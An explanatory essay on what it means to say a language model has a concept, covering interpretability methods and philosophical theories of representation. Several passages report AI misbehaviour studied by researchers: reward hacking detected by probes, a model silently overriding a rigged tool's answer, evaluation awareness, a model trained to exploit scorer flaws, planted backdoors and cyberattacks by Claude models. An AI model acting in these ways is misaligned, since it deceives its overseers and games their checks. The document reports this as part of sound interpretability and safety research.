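# Attributing concepts to language models: representational content, prediction or interpretation

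## What is claimed when a model is said to have a concept

A concept attribution is a statement that an AI model, or some state inside it, has or stands for a certain concept. Such statements are common in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work through their internal activity. In a well-known example from May 2024, a team at the AI company Anthropic identified a direction in the internal activity of its language model Claude 3 Sonnet and labelled it "Golden Gate Bridge". *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported that activity along this direction was strongest on references to the bridge, in several languages and in pictures as well as text. When the team forced the activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic's public notice, *Golden Gate Claude*, said more simply that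 one of the things inside the model "was the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge".

People disagree about what it means to say that a model has a concept, such as the concept of a particular bridge. It may mean that something in the model represents the bridge, roughly as a word or a thought does. It may only be a short way of predicting when a certain part of the model becomes active and what happens next. Or it may mainly show how the speaker is inclined to interpret the model.

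### Models, activations and features

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple units, loosely called neurons, arranged in layers and joined by connections of varying strength. Each unit adds up the numbers that reach it, weighting each by the strength of its connection, and passes a result to the next layer. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the connection strengths over a vast number of examples until the predictions are good. A further stage of training then turns this text predictor into a chatbot that follows instructions (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). Nobody writes rules about particular subjects, such as bridges, into the model at either stage.

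An activation is the number that a unit puts out on a given input. The activations of a whole layer form a list of numbers, or vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A direction in that space gives each unit a fixed weight, and an input's score along the direction is the weighted sum of its activations. In a toy layer of three units, for example, a sentence with activations (3, 1, 2) has a score along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) of 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. Another sentence, with activations (4, 5, −3), scores 2.4 + 0 − 2.4 = 0, even though the first unit is more active. The score along a direction can therefore reflect something that no single unit's activation shows.

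A feature is a direction of this kind, or sometimes a single unit, that researchers treat as one item and try to label. Anthropic's team found its features by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's activations down into a large set of directions, with only a few active at once. The autoencoder's scoring rule is a little more complicated than the toy sum. The largest set had about 34 million directions. The bridge feature was number 31,164,353 in that set, and researchers named it afterward.

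### Vehicle, content and error

Researchers use the word "feature" both for things inside a model and for things outside it, which causes trouble. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things inside the model that researchers call features, including neurons, directions and parts of circuits. The online essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* cites well-known interpretability papers that switch between the two uses, applying the word to a component of the network and then to a dog's head in a photograph.

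*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends a distinction that philosophers of mind have long used, between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the physical or mathematical state that does the representing, such as the lines on a map or a pattern of activations. The content is what the vehicle represents, which is why the vehicle can be accurate or mistaken. The content of the map is the layout of the terrain. The content of the Anthropic feature is a suspension bridge in California, if the feature's label is right and means what it appears to mean. Nobody disputes that there is a direction in the model's activation space, but it is much less clear whether that direction is a vehicle with a content of its own.

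Contents come in several kinds. A name has reference, meaning that it picks out a particular thing. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" have the same reference, but someone can understand both names without knowing this, so philosophers distinguish a name's reference from its sense, the way it presents the thing it refers to. A full sentence has truth conditions, the circumstances in which it would be true. "The Golden Gate Bridge is closed today" is true if the bridge is closed today, whereas the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" alone is neither true nor false. Anthropic's label doesn't specify which kind of content is meant. The feature might work like a name for the bridge, or like a statement that this stretch of text is about the bridge. Williams and colleagues, following the philosopher David Chalmers, warn that generic talk of features hides this difference.

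A state misrepresents when it is wrong about its object, as when a cow on a dark night triggers a state that means "horse". Misrepresentation matters in the philosophy of representation because it separates representing from merely reacting. Millière and Buckner use the standard example of a frog with a neural state that flies, and occasionally bees, trigger. The frog is wrong about the bees if the state means "fly", but not if it means "fly or bee". The bridge feature raises the same puzzle because it is also weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. Weak activation on a paragraph about Alcatraz would be a mistake if the feature means "Golden Gate Bridge", but correct if it means "San Francisco landmark". If the feature means nothing, the activation would be neither correct nor mistaken.

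### What "concept" can mean

The word "concept" is no more precise than "feature". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main views of what concepts are, and the meaning of a claim about a language model depends a good deal on which view the speaker has in mind.

Most cognitive scientists take a concept to be a mental representation, a recurring item in the mind from which thoughts are built, with a physical vehicle and a content. On this view, someone has the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge if they have a representation of that sort for it. Some philosophers, many of them suspicious of inner representations, take a concept to be an ability. For them, someone has the concept if they can tell the bridge from other bridges and draw sensible conclusions about it, whatever goes on inside them. Research on animals often uses the word in a similar way.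 According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts*, researchers often ask whether an animal's behaviour generalises across a whole category.

On the remaining view, a concept is an abstract meaning, the sense of a word or phrase, which many thinkers can grasp but which belongs to none of them. A direction in a network, like a printed word, could express such a concept but could not be one. Abstract meanings can also exist without anyone grasping them. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that there may be concepts human beings will never acquire, because of their intellectual limits or because the sun destroys humanity first.

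Interpretability researchers rarely say which of these they intend, and their usage varies. Anthropic's public notice treats the features as concepts found inside the model. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) distinguishes features from concepts. It treats a feature as a unit in the sparse autoencoder, and the feature's relation to any human concept as a question for investigation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey, defines a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across contexts, and adds that it need not have any natural human description. The survey uses "feature" for the manipulable form that a concept takes inside a model. This definition of a concept fits none of the philosophers' three views exactly, but it is closest to the abstract one.

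The claim also depends on whether the speaker attributes the concept to the whole model or to part of it. "Claude has the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge" is about the whole model, while "Feature 31,164,353 stands for the Golden Gate Bridge" is about one small part, and neither follows from the other without further argument. Daniel Dennett gives the example of a chess computer. An observer may reasonably say that it thinks it should get its queen out early, while its programmers know that nothing inside it represents that thought. Similarly, a model might handle every question about the Golden Gate Bridge without any single direction that represents the bridge. Barez and colleagues make a related point about refusal, the tendency of chatbots to decline certain requests. Researchers have found one direction that controls refusal, but other structures in the model may matter too.

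Inferring from a feature to the whole model needs as much care. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, but cautioned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, do make the inference for the bridge feature. They hold that the feature unites many descriptions of one object and also drives the output. They conclude that the model has acquired a functional analogue of conceptual understanding, although the experiments were on the feature.

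### Four readings of one label

There are four main ways to understand the statement that the feature stands for the Golden Gate Bridge. They differ most visibly in what counts as a mistake.

On the content reading, the statement is true only if the feature represents the bridge. If the feature represents something else, or nothing, the label is wrong even if it predicts the feature's activity perfectly.

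On the functional reading, the label is shorthand for what activates the feature and what the feature causes. Text and images about the bridge activate it, and it makes the model's output more likely to be about the bridge. The label is correct if the feature has those causes and effects.

On the interpretationist reading, the statement that a model has a concept is true if the best overall interpretation of the model includes that statement. A label could fit what has been observed of a feature and still be wrong, if the best interpretation of the whole model gives that feature a different role.

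On the expressive reading, a researcher who applies the label expresses a disposition to interpret the feature as standing for the bridge. This differs from reporting the disposition, much as "ouch" differs from "I am in pain". The label does not describe a content that the feature has, so it cannot misdescribe one. Someone who calls the label wrong is declining to interpret the feature that way, and will usually have reasons.

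Researchers' definitions tend to be close to the functional reading. For Barez and colleagues, a feature corresponds to a concept when its activity is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" the concept's presence or expression. The philosopher of science Timo Freiesleben, in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), gives two conditions for a part of a model to represent a concept: the part becomes active on instances of the concept, and removing or altering the part changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. Freiesleben adds that "represents" has its scientific sense here, which does not imply thought, as when the variable *m* represents mass in Newton's law of gravity.

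An early complaint about the bridge label shows how the readings differ in practice. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes by another interpretability researcher, compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid", because it fits only when the feature is very active. The notes estimate by eye that this is under 10% of the times the feature is active at all. In the median case, Anthropic's own automatic scoring rates the text as unrelated to the bridge.

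If all of that is correct, a defender of the content reading has to ask whether the weak activations are errors about the bridge or a sign that the feature represents something broader. On the functional reading, the label is incomplete, and changing it to "Golden Gate Bridge, at high strength" would fix much of the problem. An interpretationist would ask whether another assignment that also covers the weak activations makes better sense of the model as a whole. On the expressive reading, the critic is less disposed than Anthropic's team to interpret the feature as standing for the bridge, and is giving the team reasons to reconsider.

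### Meaning, fact and evidence

Arguments about a label like this one often confuse three questions: what the label means, whether the feature has what the label ascribes to it, and whether the evidence shows that it does. These questions are easy to separate in medicine. A broken thermometer can leave a doctor without good evidence of a fever, but it doesn't change what "fever" means or whether the patient has one.

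Interpretability makes these questions harder to separate, partly because definitions like Freiesleben's also serve as test procedures. If representing the bridge just means becoming active in response to it and affecting what the model says about it, then an experiment that measures both comes close to answering all the questions at once. Some worries still concern only one question. Templeton and colleagues admit difficulty in measuring how reliably the feature becomes active when a text mentions the bridge, which is a gap in the evidence on any reading. Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who grants that the feature is a specific correlate of the bridge but denies that it is *about* the bridge. More measurements of the same correlation would not persuade this sceptic, because the disagreement is over what "about" requires.

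Other worries are ambiguous. Barez and colleagues write that labels reflect "possibly subjective human choices", and that several accounts of a mechanism can fit the same causal findings. This could mean either that one account is correct but researchers cannot yet tell which, or that no fact makes any one of them the correct account.

Millière and Buckner illustrate the practical consequences of the distinction with a model that tracks whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Researchers can show that the model's activations contain this information by training a simple classifier to read it off. They can show that the model uses the information by erasing it and observing that the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects. Millière and Buckner argue that even if both results were beyond doubt, they would not establish that the internal state can be correct or incorrect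 about grammatical number. Establishing that requires a theory of what the state has the function of representing. Two researchers could therefore accept every measurement and still disagree about whether the state represents number, if only one of them thinks representation requires the possibility of error. On the expressive reading, even someone who answers this question of fact with "yes, it stands for the plural" is voicing an interpretation.

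## How researchers assign concepts to internal features

To label a feature, researchers take measurements and then choose words to describe them. The boundary between these two steps depends on the tool, and in much recent work researchers use another AI model to choose the words.

### Linear probes

The simplest tool is the linear probe. The classifier that reads grammatical number off a model's activations, in Millière and Buckner's example, is a probe of this kind. To build one, a researcher picks a concept in advance, such as "plural subject", and collects sentences that have it and sentences that lack it. The model processes the sentences, and the researcher records the activation vector h at one layer for each. Training then looks for a direction w and an offset b that bring the quantity

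p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

close to 1 for the plural sentences and close to 0 for the others. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so p can serve as a probability. In the toy layer of three units described earlier, one sentence scored 3.4 along the chosen direction and the other scored 0. With an offset of −2, the probe gives the first a probability of 0.80 and the second 0.12. A cruder method skips the training and takes the average activation on sentences with the concept, minus the average on sentences without it. The difference is itself a direction.

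Researchers measure the probe's accuracy on sentences that were not used in training, but the concept comes entirely from them, since they chose it and sorted the examples. If the plural sentences happen to be longer than the singular ones, the probe may be detecting sentence length rather than grammatical number, and its accuracy on similar sentences would be just as high.

Researchers still use probes heavily. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which an AI agent earns its reward by cheating on a task instead of doing it. Goodfire built probes that detect reward hacking in real time. The word "know" in the title goes further than these results. The signal could be the model's recognition that it is cheating, but taken alone it could also track the kind of task on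 which models tend to cheat.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find what the researcher thought to look for. The sparse autoencoder, which produced the bridge feature, starts without any concept. It has two halves. An encoder turns the activation vector h into a long list of feature strengths f, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the matrix W₂ is one feature's direction, so the rebuilt vector ĥ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a constant. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this total as small as possible:

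‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes every active feature costly. (Anthropic's version also multiplies each strength by the length of its feature's direction. Otherwise training could cut the penalty for free by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.)

The researcher sets λ, and this choice can change how the autoencoder splits an activation into features, even when the language model stays the same. Suppose the autoencoder can rebuild an activation using three features, whose strengths add up to 4, with an error of 0.1, or using one feature, with a strength of 2 and an error of 0.6. Training favours the option with the lower total of error plus λ times summed strength. At λ = 0.1 the totals are 0.5 and 0.8, so training favours the three features. At λ = 0.5 they are 2.1 and 1.6, so it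 favours the single feature.

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A perfect reconstruction would explain 100%, and one no better than always guessing the average activation would explain 0%. In the largest autoencoder, about two-thirds of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

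The autoencoder outputs a set of numbered, unnamed directions and their strengths on each token. Researchers connect feature 31,164,353 to a bridge only once they look at the texts on which it is active.

### Automatic labels and their scores

A person can read the top texts for one feature in a few minutes, but can't do this for 34 million features. In automatic labelling, a second model reads the texts instead. In the first large study of this kind, *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019.

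For each neuron, the researchers collected the short excerpts on which it was most active. They gave GPT-4 these excerpts token by token, with each activation rounded to a whole number from 0 to 10, and GPT-4 wrote a brief description of what the neuron responds to. To score the description, they had GPT-4 use it alone to predict the neuron's activation on every token of new excerpts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect positive linear relation and 0 for no linear relation.

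If a neuron's real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, a good label might lead to predictions of 0, 0, 9 and 1, which would score 0.99. A vaguer label that led to predictions of 5, 0, 5 and 0 would score 0.46.

Most scores were low. Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, had a label scoring above 0.7, roughly the score at which a label explains half of the variance. Half of the fresh excerpts in this test were ones that strongly activated the neuron, which made high scores easier to get. On randomly chosen text alone, only 732 neurons had a label scoring above 0.7. Human contractors' labels also scored poorly in absolute terms, so GPT-4's writing was not the only cause of the low scores.

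The real activations are measurements, while the label is GPT-4's interpretation of a handful of excerpts. The score is calculated exactly, but one of the two sets of numbers used to calculate it consists of GPT-4's guesses about what the label implies. A correct label therefore gets a low score if GPT-4 has trouble applying it.

In many later studies, the second model sees a label and a mixture of passages and only has to pick out the ones that activate the feature. For the bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues instead had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well the label fitted each activating text, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). These are the ratings that were high for strong activations and poor for weak ones. Because this method starts with texts that activated the feature, it cannot find texts about the bridge that failed to activate it.

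Single neurons look easier to interpret now than they did in 2023. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, describes preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a more recent language model. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata credits better tools and more modern models, and argues that researchers can study neurons directly, without first training an autoencoder to untangle them.

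The figures of 1.7% and 90% measure different things, though. The first is the share of neurons whose label passes a fixed correlation threshold, and the second is the share that auditors judged to have one job. Cammarata acknowledges that the second figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". For example, one neuron responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines, and it is a matter of judgement whether that is one job or several. The same neuron also seemed to have unrelated jobs until a closer look showed that it often becomes active when "boat" is about to come next. The labelling tool had missed this because it used only the text before each token.

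*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points to results showing that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random connection strengths, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a similar result in neuroscience. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that "predicted" social emotions, because the standard analysis didn't correct for the huge number of comparisons. A label's score therefore means little until one knows what score the same method gets on a random network. Even a label that passes every such test can mislead, and some features can't be labelled at all.

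### Steering

All of these labels describe what comes before an activation. Steering tests what comes after it. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction v to the model's activations while the model is running,

h′ = h + αv,

and compares the output with and without the addition. To make the model describe itself as the bridge, Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature's strength at a chosen value c, whatever the text. This amounts to adding (c − f)d, where f is the feature's ordinary strength on that token and d is its direction.

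Steering shows that a direction affects the model's output, which reading activating texts cannot show. The researcher controls the size of the push and anyone can read the output, but someone still has to judge whether it is "about the bridge". That is easy in this case and much harder for a label like "deception". The bridge experiment also used a strength of ten times the normal maximum, which does not occur on any ordinary text. It therefore shows what the direction can do when forced, but not how much it contributes when the model answers a normal question about San Francisco. A sensible control is to push just as hard in a random direction, since any large push may disturb a model.

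This crude method often works well for practical purposes. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, cited Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested. Simple steering worked better in that research than more complex methods, and Nanda gave this as one reason the team turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models.

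### Asking the model about its own state

Researchers can ask a steered model whether it notices anything unusual in its activations. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (*Transformer Circuits Thread*, October 2025).

Lindsey used the same difference-of-averages method to make a vector for each of 50 words, asking the model to talk about the word, recording its activations, and subtracting the average for other words. At the start of a trial, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind and would do so in only some trials. Lindsey then steered the model with one of the vectors, which is called concept injection, and asked if it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

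A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before it mentioned the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the answer from the odd text it had just written. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the concept at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The model tended to miss weak injections, and very strong ones made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text.

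Twenty percent is low, but a model that was guessing would almost never name the right word, and a model that simply said yes would have produced false alarms. The experiment's great advantage is that Lindsey inserted the vectors and so knew which one was present. Interpretation plays a small part, in the assumption that a vector made from requests about bread carries the concept of bread, and in the decision to call a correct answer "noticing".

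In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether the word was intentional. The model usually answered that it was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for that word into the activations from before the word appeared, the model's answers more often described the word as intentional and gave an invented reason for it. The answers therefore depended partly on the model's earlier internal state, not only on the text. Because the model invented these reasons, its reports can't simply be taken at face value.

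### Training models to translate activations

A model that hasn't been trained to interpret activations reports their content correctly only some of the time, and researchers have begun to train models to do it. In LatentQA, an approach from 2024, the trained model receives another model's activations and a question in plain English. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know. For example, they might instruct the original model to bring up paradoxes in quantum mechanics, take its activations from the later conversation, and ask the trained model what the assistant will talk about.

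Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider mixture of tasks, adding classification and predicting the text around an activation. Even narrowly trained oracles handled quite unfamiliar material, and more varied training improved them further. In one demonstration, the researchers had trained a model to play a game in which it had to get the user to guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified both the aim of the game and the word, "tree", from the activations.

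That answer is easy to check because the researchers chose the word, but what it shows about the model is less certain. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem called text inversion. An activation carries a lot of information about the text that produced it, so an oracle can reconstruct the text and then answer as any reader of it would. Its answers will often be correct about the conversation but may have nothing to do with how the model was processing it. The paper proposes better conversational data, activations from several layers and positions at once, and a stronger injected signal. It predicts that the largest gains will come from a better training task, which nobody has found yet.

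Natural language autoencoders do without known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a pair of language models at Anthropic. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs of English. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and has to produce the activation again. Training rewards both for reducing

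‖h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))‖².

The design is like a sparse autoencoder's, but with a passage of text in the middle instead of a list of feature strengths. The trained versions explain 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

That formula doesn't require the prose to make sense. Two language models could in principle develop a private code, and in some early runs the text did degenerate into gibberish while the variance explained went up. To prevent this, the team added a preliminary stage of training on examples that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. They gave Opus snippets of text and asked it to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" where each one breaks off. The team acknowledges in the paper that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". So although the reconstruction error is measured, the verbalizer first learned how to word its descriptions from Opus's guesses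 about another model's inner workings.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the reconstructor did almost as well as before. This is good evidence that the ordinary meaning of the words carries the information, since translation would probably destroy a hidden code. They also tested the explanations for facts they could expect the activations to contain. The explanations improved on these tests during training, though sometimes only slightly, as with a rise from 83% to 86% on one classification task.

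The details are much less trustworthy. On a passage about Korean historical records, an explanation named a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Explanations typically have the right theme but made-up specifics. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims that recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens are more often true, and removing a true claim hurts the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but only on average. All of these checks are for claims about the input text, which anyone can verify by reading it, but there is no such reference for claims about what the model believes or intends.

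The team also used the explanations to steer the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 writes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the explanation at the end of that line mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and "habit" to "house", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. About half the time, the model ended its second line with "mouse" or "house". Some of the other attempts were nonsense. In a second experiment, the prompt offered a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made the model give odd numbers more often, and a random vector was less effective. This result is more telling because neither word names a number, so the edit can't have worked merely by making a particular answer more likely.

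A verbalizer's output can still need considerable interpretation, as one case from the safety review of Opus 4.6 shows. A user asked for a sum whose answer is 491 and told the model to use a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The verbalizer's explanations of the activation at the token where the model gave its answer referred to deception. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model was registering the discrepancy and, because no such references appeared earlier, that it had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces the influence of autoencoder features on the output, confirmed that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. It did not settle what "deception" in the explanations stood for, so the researchers had to judge how seriously to take the word.

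The team's figures on evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is in a test, involve the same layers. The researchers obtained explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript, and an AI grader flagged the transcript if any of them referred to a test. (Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.) The grader flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, which the team treated as background noise. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. The rate went up when the researchers steered the model towards test-related activations and tended to go down when they made the test questions more realistic, so the measure responds to what it should. But the researchers note that its absolute level means little, and that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes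 it is in a test 20% of the time. In one evaluation, which tests whether the model will blackmail an engineer, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model stated that it suspected a test.

Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), omits most of this caution. Its subtitle is "Turning Claude’s thoughts into text", and it states that activations encode those thoughts, like neural activity in the brain.

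*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, another tool from the same company, which needs no model trained to translate activations into text. The lens estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would change those at the last layer, on average over many positions. Multiplying an activation by this average and passing the result through the model's own final step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers then read the top few tokens as the concepts present at that layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that brings out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. It discards groups of activations that give poor readouts and filters out spurious tokens. The lens calculates its scores directly, without a second model that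 could invent details. But its output is a list of single tokens, and the reader has to work out how they are connected.

### What the translations are good for so far

These tools have changed what Anthropic's interpretability team works on. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had long aimed mainly to understand models fully, by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. This has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is going better. The team now favours research that could help with safety within about 18 months.

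What a model writes may become a worse guide to what it is doing. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. The team thinks this makes it more urgent to monitor models by inspecting their activations directly. Such monitoring can already catch some problems that reading the output would miss, but the team does not yet consider it reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

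This is roughly what we would expect given the errors in the explanations. A monitor can be useful if it gets the theme right, because its job is to flag transcripts where something like cheating keeps coming up, so that a person can look more closely. The team also investigates particular incidents, such as cyberattacks by Claude models on real targets, and Lindsey notes that these inquiries often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. A wrong detail matters far more in these cases, and the verbalizer tends to invent details.

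The tools did best in the auditing experiments of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The team asked an AI agent to find out what was wrong with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. For example, the system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. A sparse autoencoder yielded a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting a flawed scorer, and it did not reliably help the agent. The verbalizer's explanations described the behaviour as an instance of known biases in the scoring system, and agents given these explanations could identify the root cause without seeing the training data. However, these agents did not find significantly more of the individual quirks, and explanations from a verbalizer trained at a later layer included specific biases but never the scoring system.

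Translation also doesn't show how a model gets from one state to the next, since each explanation covers a single activation. Some of what a model has learned may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a planted backdoor, a hidden phrase that triggers bad behaviour. The model may be unable to state the phrase even when mechanistic methods can detect it.

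## What it takes for an internal state to have representational content

On the content reading, labeling a feature "Golden Gate Bridge" is a claim about what the feature represents, and whether the claim is true does not depend on anyone's interpretation. If the feature represents the bridge, it did so before anyone at Anthropic looked at the texts that activate it. Some philosophers hold that content is only a gloss that interpreters add for their own purposes. Defenders of the content reading think content helps explain why a system succeeds or fails, because the outcome can depend on whether its internal states are right about the world.

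These defenders must explain what gives a state its content. The explanation would be circular if it relied on anything that already has meaning, such as a researcher's intentions. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023), philosophers of cognitive science largely agree that content must be explained by natural relations between internal states and things outside them. They disagree about which relations matter. The main candidates are information, function, structure and role in reasoning.

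### Information and the disjunction problem

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever reliably causes it, or whatever it carries information about. Smoke carries information about fire in this sense. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure, mutual information:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

H(z) is the average uncertainty about z, in bits, and H(z | R) is the average uncertainty that remains once the state R is known. R carries information about z if H(z | R) is less than H(z).

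Suppose a field contains one animal each night, either a horse or a cow, with equal probability. An observer has an internal state that becomes active for every horse and for one cow in five, because some cows look like horses in the dark. The uncertainty about whether the animal is a horse is 1 bit before anyone checks the state and 0.39 bits on average afterwards, so the state carries 0.61 bits of information about whether the animal is a horse. But the state is active exactly when the animal is "a horse or a horse-like cow", and it carries 0.97 bits about that. If a state's content is whatever it carries the most information about, this state means "horse or horse-like cow", and the observer is not mistaken even when a cow activates it.

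Covariation alone can't show that any activation of a state is an error, because someone can always list everything that activates the state, join the items with "or", and claim that the state represents the whole list. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out the related difficulty that a causal chain has many links. An animal reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image activates the state. The state covaries with all of these, so covariation alone doesn't determine which one it represents.

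Language models have a long chain of this kind, in which the bridge caused people to write about it and their text activates the feature. The feature tracks the text much more closely than it tracks the bridge, since people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional, as Williams (2025) notes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*. The problem is worse in larger models, because they offer more opportunities for accidental correlations between their activations and any given property, according to a 2026 mathematical result cited by Landau and Keren.

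Fodor's own solution was to compare the causes. Cows activate the state only because horses do, but horses would activate it even if no cow ever did, so the state means "horse". Applying this to the bridge feature requires knowing whether texts about Alcatraz activate it only because texts about the bridge do. That depends on how the model would have turned out under different training, which is hard to test on a finished model.

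### Function and history

Most philosophers who base representation on information add a condition about the state's history. On teleosemantic theories, a state represents z if the system acquired or kept the state because carrying information about z helped the system succeed. This selection can happen through evolution or learning.

This solves the problem of the cows in many cases. Suppose the observer's state persisted because it led to successful riding. Only horses contributed to that, so the state means "horse" and misrepresents a cow at night, however often that mistake happens. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm harms them much less than a missed predator. But the content can still be vague. A frog's habit of snapping at small black flying things persisted because those things were usually flies,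 but also because they were usually food, so the frog's history fits both "fly" and "food".

For a language model, training plays the role of selection. If weak activity on texts about Alcatraz helped the model predict the next word, that activity is part of why training kept the feature, and the feature's content is probably something broader than the bridge. If those activations were a by-product that never helped, they are errors. Only the language model's own training counts, so a direction that is useful only to Anthropic's separately trained autoencoder has no function in the model.

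Donald Davidson's Swampman is the best-known objection to theories that make content depend on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact physical duplicate of a human being. The duplicate walks and talks like the original, but it has no evolutionary or personal past, so on a strict historical theory none of its states represents anything. Many people find this hard to accept, because the duplicate's internal workings are the same as a person's.

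Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the connection strengths of Claude 3 Sonnet. Every probe, label and steering experiment would give the same results on both models. But if content depends on history, only the trained model would have a feature that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. (An ordinary copy of a trained model is different, because its connection strengths result from training.) On that view, no experiment on a finished network can establish that its states have content unless researchers also know how the network came about.

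Landau and Keren describe a reply by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first. He thinks it acquires content as it interacts with its surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success. This reply helps less with the accidental Claude, whose connection strengths might never change again. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that learning from examples in a prompt counts as real learning, but the model loses what it learns this way when the conversation ends.

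The Swampman case is a reason to doubt historical theories, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether the models people use have content, because those models have a training history.

### Structure and conceptual role

Another theory compares internal states to maps. A map represents a city partly because the distances between its marks mirror the distances between places. On this theory, a set of internal states represents a set of things if the relations among the states match the relations among the things, and if the system uses the match, so that its success depends on how close the match is.

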